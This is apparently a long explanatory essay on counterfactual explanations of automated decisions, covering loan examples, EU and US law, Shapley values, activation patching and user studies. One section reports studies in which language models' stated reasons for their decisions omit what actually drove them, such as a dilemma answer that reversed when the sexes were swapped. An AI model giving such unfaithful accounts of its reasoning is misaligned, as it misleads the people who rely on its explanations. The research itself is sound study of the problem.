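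The counterfactual a lender provides cannot replace these checks. Suppose a lender uses the same formula as Anna's but deducts 15 points from applicants it records as black. Grace, who is black, has an income of 45, a debt of 10 and four years in her job. She scores 28, but would score 43 without the deduction. An income of 57 would raise her score to 40, at a weighted distance of 1.5. If the lender counts a change of race as a distance of 2 and reports only the nearest counterfactual, it will tell her about her income and not mention race, although changing only her recorded race would have got her the loan.

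A search that minimises the distance will not change race unless doing so helps to reach the target. If the resulting counterfactual changes race, Wachter and colleagues say, the person's treatment depended on it. In their law-school data, counterfactuals changed the race of black students but not of white students, even though the same network had scored both groups.

Wachter and colleagues add that a decision's dependence on race does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, because using race may be legally justified. They also expect large-scale statistics to be better than individual explanations at uncovering systematic bias. Huang and Grote's claim is about the individual, so it is compatible with this view. A model can perform equally well for every group and still treat one person differently because of race, and a model that harms a group does not necessarily harm every member.

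They conclude that the right counterfactual is useful evidence of discrimination, but that nobody has a reliable way to ensure the complainant receives it. Explanation hacking makes this worse, since the lender can choose which true statement to send. Giving people the main reason for a decision would not solve the problem either, because even if race was a minor factor, the decision might have been different for an applicant of another race.

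### A pattern that does not fit the person

A model that is generally accurate and uses only permissible features can still be wrong about a particular person. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia and fatigue, so diet is a sensible feature for the model to use. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and people with his condition tend to have too much iron. If the model is right about 95% of people, he has good grounds for thinking he is in the other 5%.

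The counterfactual shows him which pattern he needs to challenge. The rest of his argument comes from his diagnosis and medical knowledge that few patients have. Choosing the most useful counterfactual for him would also require knowing where the model goes wrong, and developers who knew that would probably have fixed it. Huang and Grote therefore conclude that counterfactuals can support this kind of complaint, but that using them this way is difficult and takes considerable resources.

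Anna might have a similar complaint. Suppose the lender favors applicants who have been in their current job for a long time, because this usually indicates steady employment, but Anna spent twelve years with her previous employer until the firm closed. A counterfactual about her time in her current job would prompt her to mention this, whereas one about her income would not.

### Errors in the data or the calculation

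Huang and Grote are most critical of counterfactuals as a way of finding errors. Suppose a bank's automated system refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The ratio might be wrong because of a clerical error, old data or a faulty formula. If the bank tells her what ratio would have been low enough, and she calculates that hers already is, she knows there has been a mistake. But errors are more or less random, so the counterfactual may not mention the faulty entry. Huang and Grote think it is easier to show people their records and ask whether they are correct.

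Anna's case supports them. Suppose she has no debt and has been in her job for five years, but her file lists a debt of 10 and four years. Her correct score is 30 − 0 + 10 = 40, so she was refused the loan because of the two errors. If the lender tells her only that an income of £42,000 would have been enough, she will check her income, find that it is right and perhaps give up. With a copy of the three entries, she would see both errors immediately.

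Wachter and colleagues had in mind a different kind of record, which may hold tens of thousands of items about someone. A counterfactual indicates which of those items affected the decision. This helps when a record is too long to read, but only with the features that the counterfactual cites. Huang and Grote also overstate their case when they say that confirming the record guarantees that any error will be found. If the bank calculated Aisha's ratio wrongly from correct data, she would have to see the ratio as well as the data to find the error.

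### Letting people query the model

Huang and Grote propose to address these problems by letting people query the model a limited number of times. Behm could ask what would have happened with a better test result, and then with a different race. He would no longer depend on the employer to select the counterfactuals, and he could use what he knows about his own life to choose his questions.

Queries are limited to protect privacy, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. The technical protections work only if the number of queries is limited. But fewer queries also mean less chance of finding evidence. For example, five queries would not cover the seven combinations of three suspect features.

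The conflict may be less severe if the lender answers only "approve" or "refuse". Three counterfactuals were enough to recover the formula Anna's lender used because each one lay exactly on the decision boundary. Seven yes-or-no answers about race, sex and age would reveal far less about the points for income. Applicants could still pool their answers, so limiting the number each person receives does not fully protect the model.

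People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache who knows every detail of their own life but not which detail matters. They suggest that someone with only a few queries could test the most plausible suspicions first or spread the queries over different kinds of feature. A model card, a short public document about a model's performance and design, could help if it also listed the features that usually matter most. Huang and Grote think many people would need a case worker with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge, an idea they take from Vredenburgh.

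All this costs money and has other drawbacks. Companies would have to reveal more of their business secrets, and people who understand a model can adjust their applications to suit it, which is easier for those who are already well off. Huang and Grote don't say how much of a burden is acceptable, but they warn against treating counterfactuals as a cheap remedy that works without other support.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

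The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest certain decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation and did not explicitly link explanations to contesting a decision. They recommended counterfactuals as a voluntary step beyond what the law required.

The Court of Justice interpreted the regulation differently in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. The information the assessment company gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The court held that people in her position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. It added that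 the main purpose of the information is to let them express their view and contest the decision.

The court said that, for profiling like CK's, the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result. A national court may therefore accept a counterfactual explanation, but the judgment does not require one in every case. It also does not specify which variations the company must describe, or how many, so a lender could apparently describe a variation in income and leave out one in years in the job.

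Other parts of the judgment give complainants more help:

- The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used. Sending a complex formula or describing every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- People can check whether their data are correct under a separate part of the right of access. This is close to what Huang and Grote recommend for Aisha.
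- A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law may not rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The judgment interprets the current GDPR. The European Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025, but they were still under negotiation in July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case.

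An explanation may not be useful even to someone who successfully demands a new decision. Wachter and colleagues point out that if a human reviewer decides the case afresh and ignores the model, the reasons for the model's decision do not affect the new one. They matter if the reviewer takes the model's assessment into account, or if the company corrects the data and runs the model again. In 2017, it was unclear which of these procedures the law would favour.

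### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a separate right to explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include systems for assessing creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

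This right, unlike the GDPR right that CK relied on, can apply when a human makes the final decision. A model counterfactual then explains only part of the decision, because a loan officer might still have refused Anna if her score had been 40. She would also need to know how the officer used the score.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act but left Article 86 unchanged. It kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026, so Article 86 formally applies from then. But it postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in Annex III, including the rule that classifies them as high-risk, until 2 December 2027. A court could decide that being listed in Annex III is enough for Article 86 to cover a system, or that nobody can use the right until the classification rule applies.

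If a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules start to apply, the Act generally covers its operator only if the system's design later changes significantly. A lender that keeps its old model could therefore remain outside Article 86 even after that date, although the GDPR would still apply to its fully automated decisions.

### Credit refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require US lenders to give applicants the principal reasons for a refusal. Anna's notice would name her income and length of employment but need not include any figures.

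If the law barred lenders from favoring applicants with long employment, this notice would help her more than a single counterfactual about income, because it would show that the lender had considered length of employment. It would help less if her file wrongly listed four years of employment instead of ten. Seeing "Length of employment" on the notice might make her suspicious, but she would not know which figure the lender had used. The lender could fix this by printing the recorded value next to each reason.

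## Judging whether a counterfactual reveals the model's reasoning

Anna's lender could replace its formula with a table. If incomes run from 0 to 100, debts from 0 to 50 and years in the job from 0 to 40, all in whole numbers, the table needs 211,191 rows, one for each possible application. A program would then look up Anna's row and find "refuse" without adding or subtracting anything. Within that range, every counterfactual that is true of the formula would also be true of the table.

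A counterfactual about inputs only states what the output would be for some other input. Two systems that give the same output for every input therefore share all their counterfactuals, so these can't show which system made the decision (the argument from equivalence). For the same reason, outsiders couldn't discover whether the program at Farah's lender checked for missed payments before it checked income.

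An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. The formula and the table are a counterexample to an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in tests of faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) quotes the assumption, which is that two models make the same predictions "if and only if they use the same reasoning process".

### Dependence as a kind of explanation

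One reply is that an explanation of an output doesn't have to describe the mechanism. *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman, 2022) takes this view from the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that explanations answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Such an explanation consists of a generalisation that relates changes in a variable X to changes in an outcome Y, and a statement of X's actual value. The generalisation must give the right outcome for that value and for at least one intervention on X that would have changed the outcome.

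For an algorithm, X is the input and Y is the output. The formula and the table then have the same explanation, because their outputs depend on their inputs in the same way. Buijsman adds that this dependence can be the reverse of the causal order in the world. If a program calculates a flagpole's height from its shadow, the shadow explains the program's output, even though the height causes the shadow.

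On this reply, a counterfactual can explain a decision even if it doesn't reveal the model's mechanism. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes "diagnostic" explanations, which expose a model's inner mechanisms, from explanations that make its output understandable. Anna doesn't need a diagnostic explanation, but an engineer who wants to know what will happen to an applicant with an income of 101 does, because the formula covers that case and the table has no row for it.

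Buijsman, however, doesn't think a counterfactual is enough by itself. Suppose a baseball breaks a window. "If the ball had been slower, the window would not have broken" helps because it suggests that a ball breaks glass above a certain speed. "If the Earth had had a much larger mass, the window would not have broken" may also be true, since the ball would have dropped to the ground first, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't think of gravity. In his view, a counterfactual about income explains a refused loan only because the applicant guesses a rule that connects income with borrowing, and she may guess wrong. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) similarly concludes that a satisfactory explanation needs both a causal equation and the counterfactuals it supports.

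In one of Buijsman's examples, an image-recognition network labelled a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but got the same picture right when the shovel was red or blue. The counterfactual usefully identifies the colour as the problem, but doesn't show which other yellow objects would cause the same mistake.

Woodward's minimum requirement is easy to meet, because the generalisation may contain errors and need only cover one case with a different outcome. "The lender approves incomes of 42 or more" fits Anna, Ben and Ella, so it is arguably a minimal explanation of Anna's refusal, although it is wrong about Carla and Dev. Buijsman therefore ranks explanations by depth. A generalisation is deeper if it is more accurate, covers more cases or uses more abstract variables. The lender's full rule is a much deeper explanation than the one Anna is likely to infer from a single counterfactual.

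*Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (Baron, 2023) discusses a review by Chou and colleagues, who argued that the counterfactual approach doesn't clearly provide causal understanding and blamed the framework in which researchers had developed it. In Anna's case, the difficulty is that she doesn't have the lender's causal equation, though it exists and is very short.

### How much of the rule a few counterfactuals determine

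Anna could recover the lender's formula from three counterfactuals by assuming that it was a weighted sum in which more income helps. One or two would leave much of it open. Multiplying every weight and the threshold by the same positive number changes no decision, so she can set the weight on income to 1 and write the rule as

I − bD + cY ≥ t.

Each counterfactual on the decision boundary gives her one equation for b, c and t. The table lists what she knows after each one.

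| Counterfactuals Anna has | Debt weight b | Years weight c | Threshold t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 42 | Unknown | Unknown | 42 − 10b + 4c |
| Also ten years in the job | Unknown | 2 | 50 − 10b |
| Also income 35 and debt 3 | 1 | 2 | 40 |

With only the first counterfactual, Anna can't rule out the one-point model or a rule that approves everyone with an income of 42 and ignores the rest of the form. The second counterfactual rules out both. But the lender might still ignore debt (b = 0 and t = 50) or deduct three points for every thousand pounds of it (b = 3 and t = 20). If it deducts three points, paying off £4,000 would have got her the loan.

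She can narrow this down if she knows how the lender chose which counterfactual to give her. One unit of the weighted distance is £8,000 of income, £4,000 of debt or three years in the job, which are worth 8, 4b and 3c points respectively. An income of 42 can be the closest counterfactual only if neither of the other two changes is worth more than 8 points. So b is at most 2, which rules out the deduction of three points, and c is at most 8/3.

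The calculation assumes that each counterfactual lies exactly on the boundary. If the lender rounds up or adds a safety margin, Anna gets an inequality instead of an equation. The calculation also assumes that the counterfactuals vary enough. An income of 36 with seven years in the job also scores exactly 40, but Anna couldn't have used it as the third counterfactual to find b, because it leaves her debt at 10. A weighted sum of twelve features would need at least twelve well-chosen counterfactuals.

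The third assumption, that the rule is a weighted sum, matters most. All three counterfactuals are also true of the version of the rule that gives 20 extra points to applicants with less than a year in their job, because none of them involves a new starter. Yet that version would approve a new starter with Anna's income and debt, whom the original formula refuses with a score of 20. If Anna assumes nothing about the form of the rule, each counterfactual tells her the decision for only one set of input values. For a large neural network, the assumption of a weighted sum is usually false, except perhaps very close to the original case.

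Amgoud and Cooper prove a related limit. No explainer can always answer, never return an empty explanation, cite only values that the person lacks, and give the same explanation to everyone who got the same decision, all at once. For example, "an income of 42" is new for Anna, but her lender also refuses people who already earn that much and owe 20. An explanation built from one person's missing values therefore can't in general also explain the decision for everyone who received it.

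### Comparison with importance scores

The main alternative to a counterfactual is a score for each feature. SHAP's scores approximate Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. To calculate them, one sets every feature to a reference value, restores the actual values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when that feature is restored, taken over all possible orders.

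Fernández-Loría and colleagues use small examples to argue that such scores explain decisions poorly. Their cases have three features, A₁, A₂ and A₃, all equal to 1, with 0 as the reference value. The system makes a positive decision if the score is at least 1. In the first example, the score is

A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ = 22.

A₃ can never affect the decision, even though it appears to be the most important feature, with a Shapley value of 10 compared with 6 each for A₁ and A₂. If A₁ or A₂ is present, the score is high enough without A₃, and if both are absent, the score is 0 with or without it.

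One could calculate Shapley values for the decision instead of the score, which correctly gives A₃ a value of zero. Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply with two more rules that produce the same values.

| When the system makes a positive decision | Shapley values for the decision | Counterfactual explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ or A₂ is present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {A₁, A₂} |
| A₁ and A₂ are both present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {A₁} and {A₂} |
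| All three are present, or exactly one of A₁ and A₂ without A₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {A₁}, {A₂} and {A₃} |

The first row corresponds to a lender that refuses people with either of Farah's problems, and the second to one that refuses only people with both. The scores don't distinguish them. In the third row, removing A₃ alone would reverse the decision, but A₃'s value is still zero because it helps in two of the six orders, hurts in two others and makes no difference in the rest.

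The same thing happened with real loans. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a model on 70% of 71,938 loans from the lending platform Lending Club and simulated a lender that refuses anyone with an estimated probability of default above 23%. For one applicant, they let only the loan amount and annual income vary. Both features had a score of 0.5, and changing either to the average would have reversed the refusal. When they lowered the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, reversing the refusal required changing both features, but the scores were still 0.5 each.

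Counterfactual explanations can omit a feature that lowered the score, as they do with Anna's debt. With reference values of 45 for income, 0 for debt and 10 for years in the job, the Shapley values for her score are −15, −10 and −12, which add up to the drop from the reference score of 65 to her 28. The irreducible counterfactual explanations are {income} and {years}, so the lender could send Anna both without mentioning the debt that lowered her score by ten points.

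The choice of reference values also made a large difference to the explanations of real loan decisions. One refused applicant had asked for $16,122 more than the average loan, and using averages as the reference values gave six counterfactual explanations of the refusal. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues instead used the values they would expect for similar approved applicants, the loan was only $123 above the reference value, and the only remaining explanation was that the applicant's income was $32,568 lower than expected.

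The argument from equivalence also applies to Shapley values. SHAP calculates them from a model's outputs, so the formula and the table get identical scores for every applicant.

### Intervening inside the model

To distinguish two systems whose outputs always match, one has to examine or change what happens between input and output. Suppose the lender has two tiny networks, each with two internal units, whose values are called activations. Both compute I − D + 2Y but group the terms differently.

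| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | I − D | I + 2Y |
| Second unit | 2Y | D |
| Score | First plus second | First minus second |
| Anna | 20 + 8 = 28 | 38 − 10 = 28 |
| Carla | 20 + 20 = 40 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| Anna, with Carla's first unit | 20 + 8 = 28, refuse | 50 − 10 = 40, approve |

Carla differs from Anna only in her years in the job. An analyst runs each network on Carla's application and records the first unit's value. The analyst then runs the network on Anna's application, replacing the first unit's value with Carla's before the network computes its output. This procedure is often called activation patching. The swap changes network B's decision, so B's first unit carries information about years that the output uses. The swap changes nothing in network A, because years reach the output through the other unit. This is still a counterfactual, but it changes an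 activation instead of an entry on Anna's form.

A table has no such units to swap, so this test would also distinguish both networks from the table. However, the test doesn't establish what a unit represents. An analyst might call network A's first unit "disposable income", but the swap only supports the claim that the unit passes on income minus debt. The test also doesn't establish how the unit gets its value. The network could contain a small table that returns 20 for an income of 30 and a debt of 10, and the equivalence problem would then recur inside the unit.

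A swap can also miss a unit that matters. Suppose a third network stores two copies of the score and approves an application if either copy reaches 40. If the analyst replaces one copy in Ben's run with Anna's 28, the network still approves him because of the other copy. Tested alone, each copy seems irrelevant, just as each of Farah's problems did under the but-for test. The analyst has to replace both to see their effect, and in a network with millions of units it is hard to know which ones to change together. Anna couldn't run any of these tests because she doesn't have access to the network itself.

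### Asking a language model what would change its answer

A language model can state a counterfactual about its own decision in plain English, without a search or access to its activations. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether such statements are true. They described people and houses to seven models and asked, for example, whether a house would cost more than $1.5 million. They then asked each model to revise the description so that the model would have given the other answer. Finally, they gave the model the revised description in a new conversation, where its first answer couldn't influence the second.

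Each of the three datasets contained every combination of values for its two to four features, which came to between 1,600 and 1,936 cases. The researchers got the model's answer to every case, so they knew its whole decision boundary and could find the closest valid counterfactual exactly.

Without further instructions, the models usually gave valid counterfactuals that changed the input far more than necessary, like telling Anna that she would have got the loan with an income of a million pounds. OpenAI's o3 was valid every time, but on the house data it overshot the closest counterfactual by an average of 42% of the greatest possible distance. When it had to make a house expensive, it chose the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases.

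When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually made changes that were too small. Average validity on the income data fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and datasets, the share of answers that matched a closest counterfactual rose from 2.9% to 14.9%, but no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

Mayne and colleagues checked several possible causes:

- Unstable answers were not the main problem. For one model, 91% of the failed counterfactuals also failed under all 50 rewordings of the original question.
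- The reasoning models could measure distance. They picked the closest of four cases at least 98% of the time, and o3 always did.
- The models may not have tried to predict themselves. In 30 reasoning transcripts, DeepSeek-R1 70B never explicitly asked what it would answer to the revised case. Telling it to do so raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

Those models are now old. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) also tested older models, but its ten models, from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, vary enough in size to show the effect of scale. Each model classified a text, edited it to reverse its own classification, and then classified the edited text to check whether the edit had worked. On film reviews, the smallest LLaMA model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage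 points with each doubling in model size.

This is consistent with the earlier result. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived and don't claim that the edits were the smallest possible. Changing "dull" to "gripping" is a fairly obvious way to reverse a verdict on a review, but to find the exact house size at which its answer changes, a model has to predict its own answers much more precisely.

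They also found that an explanation can look better while becoming less accurate. In one condition, the model first listed the words responsible for its answer and then changed only those. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, 60% of these edits fell on words people had marked as evidence, compared with 48% when the model continued the original conversation. But these edits reversed its answer only 82% of the time, compared with 94%.

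### Influences that the stated reasons omit

An edited input can also test an explanation that isn't a counterfactual. A model's stated reasons for a decision should help someone predict what it will decide in a similar case. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Most pairs came from real data and differed in at most two features.

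Five other models predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, once with and once without its explanation of the first. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has removed 30% of the errors. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Scores rose with size among the smaller open models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones.

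Some explanations did much worse than the averages suggest. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the four men. Under the stated principle, it should have continued straight both times, so the principle can't be the whole reason for its choice. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

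A single reversal could still be an accident, since each model answered each question only once. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns against treating single outputs as definitive evidence, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. Mayne, Kang and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness by having two open models answer repeatedly. Someone who always predicted the model's most likely answer would have removed only 78% of the errors for one model and 91% for the other. The explanations removed about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for less than half of the errors that remained.

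On the income data, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more common, while changes in sex, race and age made little difference, so such omissions did not mainly hide social bias. The explanations were least useful on the moral dilemmas, where they removed only 6% of the errors.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues also tested whether a model's explanations contain information about itself that outsiders lack. They replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the figures were 35.9% and 31.7%, so another model's explanation provided nearly nine-tenths of the benefit. The small remainder is evidence of some self-knowledge. It doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the information is unavailable from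 the model's behaviour, because the other model had only one answer to work from. Someone who could test the model on many edited cases might learn as much without reading any explanation.

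## Testing what people learn from the explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues judged language models' explanations by whether they helped other models predict the next decision. Anna's lender could run the same test with people by showing them some of its decisions with explanations and then asking what it would decide about someone new. Researchers rarely run such tests. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which only 7% of papers proposing a method for counterfactual explanations evaluated it with users in any way. Many researchers have instead argued from psychology that people explain things to one another by comparing what happened with what didn't, so they should find counterfactual explanations easy to understand and useful.

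### How people choose what to cite

Much of the psychology comes from a survey of more than 250 publications by Miller (2018), *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. He thought that most researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that the people who know a model best are poorly placed to judge what will help a layperson. He draws four main conclusions:

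- People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they don't state the foil.
- They rarely expect a complete list of causes. They select one or two, and their biases influence the selection.
- They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam won't be content to hear that most students got about 50%.
- Explaining is part of a conversation, so explainers adapt to what they think the other person already believes.

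Some of the evidence for contrast comes from Chin-Parker and Cantelon, who had some people describe robots and others explain why the robots belonged to a particular category. Those who explained mentioned fewer features and concentrated on the ones that distinguished one category from another. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller also discusses, don't accept that every why-question has a foil. They think that people often ask a plain "why" out of curiosity and want to hear the whole chain of causes. Their objection matters less for refused loans, since applicants were nearly always hoping for approval.

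The best-known study of selection is by Kahneman and Tversky. In their story, Mr Jones dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. Some participants read that Jones had taken an unusual route home, and others that he had left work earlier than usual. They completed a sentence beginning "if only", as his family might. Participants tended to imagine undoing whichever event was unusual in their version. Those asked to answer as the teenager's family might instead more often undid something the teenager had done.

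People also prefer causes that someone could control. In a study by Girotto and colleagues, four events delay a man on his way home, where he finds his wife unconscious. She later dies. One of the events is his decision to stop at a bar, and participants overwhelmingly imagined undoing that one, wherever it came in the sequence. McCloy and Byrne varied the story so that the man could control several of the delays, and found that people were more likely to blame the ones they considered inappropriate, such as stopping for a burger.

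Breaking a rule can strongly affect how people judge causes. In another experiment, two people took the last pens, but only one had permission. When participants rated how far each person's action caused the shortage, the person without permission scored more than three times as high. The psychologist Denis Hilton concludes that people in such cases seem to take "cause" to mean "morally or institutionally responsible".

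These habits would probably lead someone to explain Anna's refusal by her income. Ben, Dev and Ella have also been in their jobs for four years, so her four years look normal, but all three earn more than she does. Given the same formula, someone who knew that the law forbids lenders to reward long service might well cite her years in the job instead, because they wouldn't expect the formula to count them.

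### Whether a natural explanation is an accurate one

Miller separates finding the causes of an event from selecting which ones to mention. If the lender selects only from the true causes, its explanation will be true however biased the selection is. So the lender can, in principle, explain as people do and still be accurate, although a true explanation can mislead Anna by what it leaves out.

Miller goes further in places, though, and suggests that if an AI system's aim is to gain trust, it may be better to give "a less likely explanation that is more convincing". He acknowledges that the explainer and the recipient would then have different goals. Such an explanation is hard to defend when it comes from a lender, which knows exactly what caused the refusal and benefits if Anna accepts it.

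Experiments described in his own survey give reasons not to treat people's preferences as a guide to the truth. Tania Lombrozo asked people to diagnose a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several. Even when her figures made several diseases more likely than one, many people chose the single disease. They were less inclined to do so when she stated the combined probability outright.

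Kulesza and colleagues tested explanations from a program that recommends songs, varying how correct the explanations were and how many of the program's reasons they included. Participants understood the program best when the explanations were both correct and complete. Completeness helped more than correctness, and people least liked explanations that were correct but incomplete, as a single counterfactual is. But more information can also do harm. Tetlock and Boettger found that irrelevant details about a student made people's predictions of his grades less extreme, apparently because they assumed the details mattered.

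*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* shares Miller's complaint that technical researchers neglect how people think. It defines a good explanation partly by how well it fits the recipient's mental model, their working picture of how something behaves. But it also warns that a doctor may follow bad advice because the explanation matches the doctor's beliefs, even though the AI model itself does not. The explanation then hides the mismatch that should have made the doctor suspicious.

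Psychology gives designers good reasons to try contrastive explanations, but designers still have to test whether people learn anything from them. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) argue in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* that the field has too often taken the usefulness of counterfactuals for granted.

### Closest and plausible counterfactuals

Kuhl and colleagues tested whether people learn more from plausible counterfactuals than from the closest ones. Participants played a game in which they looked after a pack of aliens in a zoo. In each of 12 rounds, a player chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack then grew or shrank. Under a rule the players weren't told, the number of leaves from plant 2 determined how fast the pack grew, but only if the player also chose one or two leaves from plant 4 or at least four from plant 5.

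After every second round, the game showed players a choice that would have given a better result. One group saw the closest such choice, while the other saw a plausible counterfactual, taken from the data used to train the model. Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible counterfactuals to help more. They recruited 100 people and analysed the results of 74, after excluding those who failed checks planned in advance.

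Instead, players who received the closest counterfactuals had larger packs in the last two rounds, although the difference between the groups over the whole game was not significant. The groups did not differ in how useful they found the feedback or in how well they could say which plants mattered. The players with the closest counterfactuals had apparently learned to make better choices without being able to explain the rule.

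This is a fairly weak reason to prefer the closest counterfactual for Anna. The players knew nothing about what aliens eat, so a typical diet meant nothing to them, and the plausible counterfactuals changed more of their choices at once. Anna knows which incomes and careers are realistic. According to work by Delaney and colleagues, cited by Röber and colleagues, people asked to write their own counterfactuals for images tend to produce broader, more typical ones, so the counterfactuals people write may not be the ones that teach them most.

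Because both groups received counterfactuals, the experiment can't show whether either kind is better than no explanation. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), which introduced the game, compared counterfactuals with no explanation and reported a benefit. An earlier study by Lim and colleagues found no benefit when people learned an abstract rule about features called A, B and C. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that their players learned because they could act on each piece of feedback immediately, whereas Lim and colleagues had separated learning from testing.

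### Satisfaction, prediction and decisions

Röber and colleagues asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI system. Each person saw only one of four conditions. One group received no explanation, one received SHAP scores for the features, and one received a single counterfactual showing what would have lowered the predicted price by 50,000. The last group received a counterfactual with a range for each feature. For Anna, the ranges might be an income of 42 to 47, a debt of 5 to 10 and four to six years in the job. The lender would approve every combination, because even the worst one scores exactly 40.

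The experiment had three parts:

1. Participants saw 20 houses with the AI's prediction and any explanation, and estimated the true price. Only the group with ranges made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations.
2. They saw 20 more houses without a prediction, and estimated both the true price and what the AI would predict. They received feedback after each house. There were no significant differences between the groups on either estimate.
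3. For each of 30 houses, they chose whether to rely on the AI or on themselves. The group with ranges relied on the AI more than the group without explanations, but not when three of the ten features were hidden.

Röber and colleagues treat the price estimates in the first part as a measure of understanding. But participants could see the AI's prediction while making these estimates, so they could do well just by staying close to it. The predictions in the second part are a better measure, and explanations did not detectably improve them. Röber and colleagues also call ranges superior to the other explanations, but the differences between the types of explanation were not significant. The group with single counterfactuals came close to a significant improvement over the control group (p = 0.079), so the experiment gives little reason to think that ranges are much better.

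The extra reliance on the AI probably helped in this task, since people tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment. It could have done harm with a worse model. The model's accuracy was the same throughout, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help people recognise when to ignore the model.

Other results are also mixed. Röber and colleagues report that people consistently say they find counterfactuals useful, but that several studies, including a 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues, found no improvement in measured understanding. They cite a 2022 study by Warren and colleagues as evidence both for and against the usefulness of counterfactuals. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes the opposite pattern in an experiment by Wang and Yin, where counterfactuals helped people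 predict the model's output but didn't reliably increase their confidence or trust in it.

People may also be satisfied with an explanation that tells them nothing, which psychologists call a placebic explanation. The lender would give Anna one if it told her that it refused her because her score was too low. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, taught 189 people to choose the best age at which to claim US Social Security. After each of ten practice problems, one group received a useful explanation, one received a placebic explanation and one received none. All three groups then solved ten new problems without help.

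People given useful explanations made smaller errors than those given placebic ones, but did not rate their explanations as more satisfying. Their advantage over people given no explanation was less certain, since it was significant for the bonus they earned (p = 0.04) but not for their average error (p = 0.07). Both figures come from the same answers, but the bonus fell by a quarter for each year of error, so errors of four years and eight years both earned nothing. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and none was a counterfactual about a model's decision. The experiment is still a useful template, because researchers can use a placebic group to test whether people are responding to the content or just to getting an answer.

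Finding out how well people understand a model requires a test, because their own ratings of their understanding can be too high. Chromik and colleagues, cited by Shymanski and colleagues, found that people who had seen explanations of individual decisions overestimated their understanding and lowered their ratings after taking a test. Asking people which explanation they prefer doesn't measure their understanding either. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) studied 41 people facing realistic credit applications over two days, and supports letting the difficulty assigned to each change vary from person to person. That helps a lender choose advice people will accept, but it doesn't show what they have learned about the lender's model.

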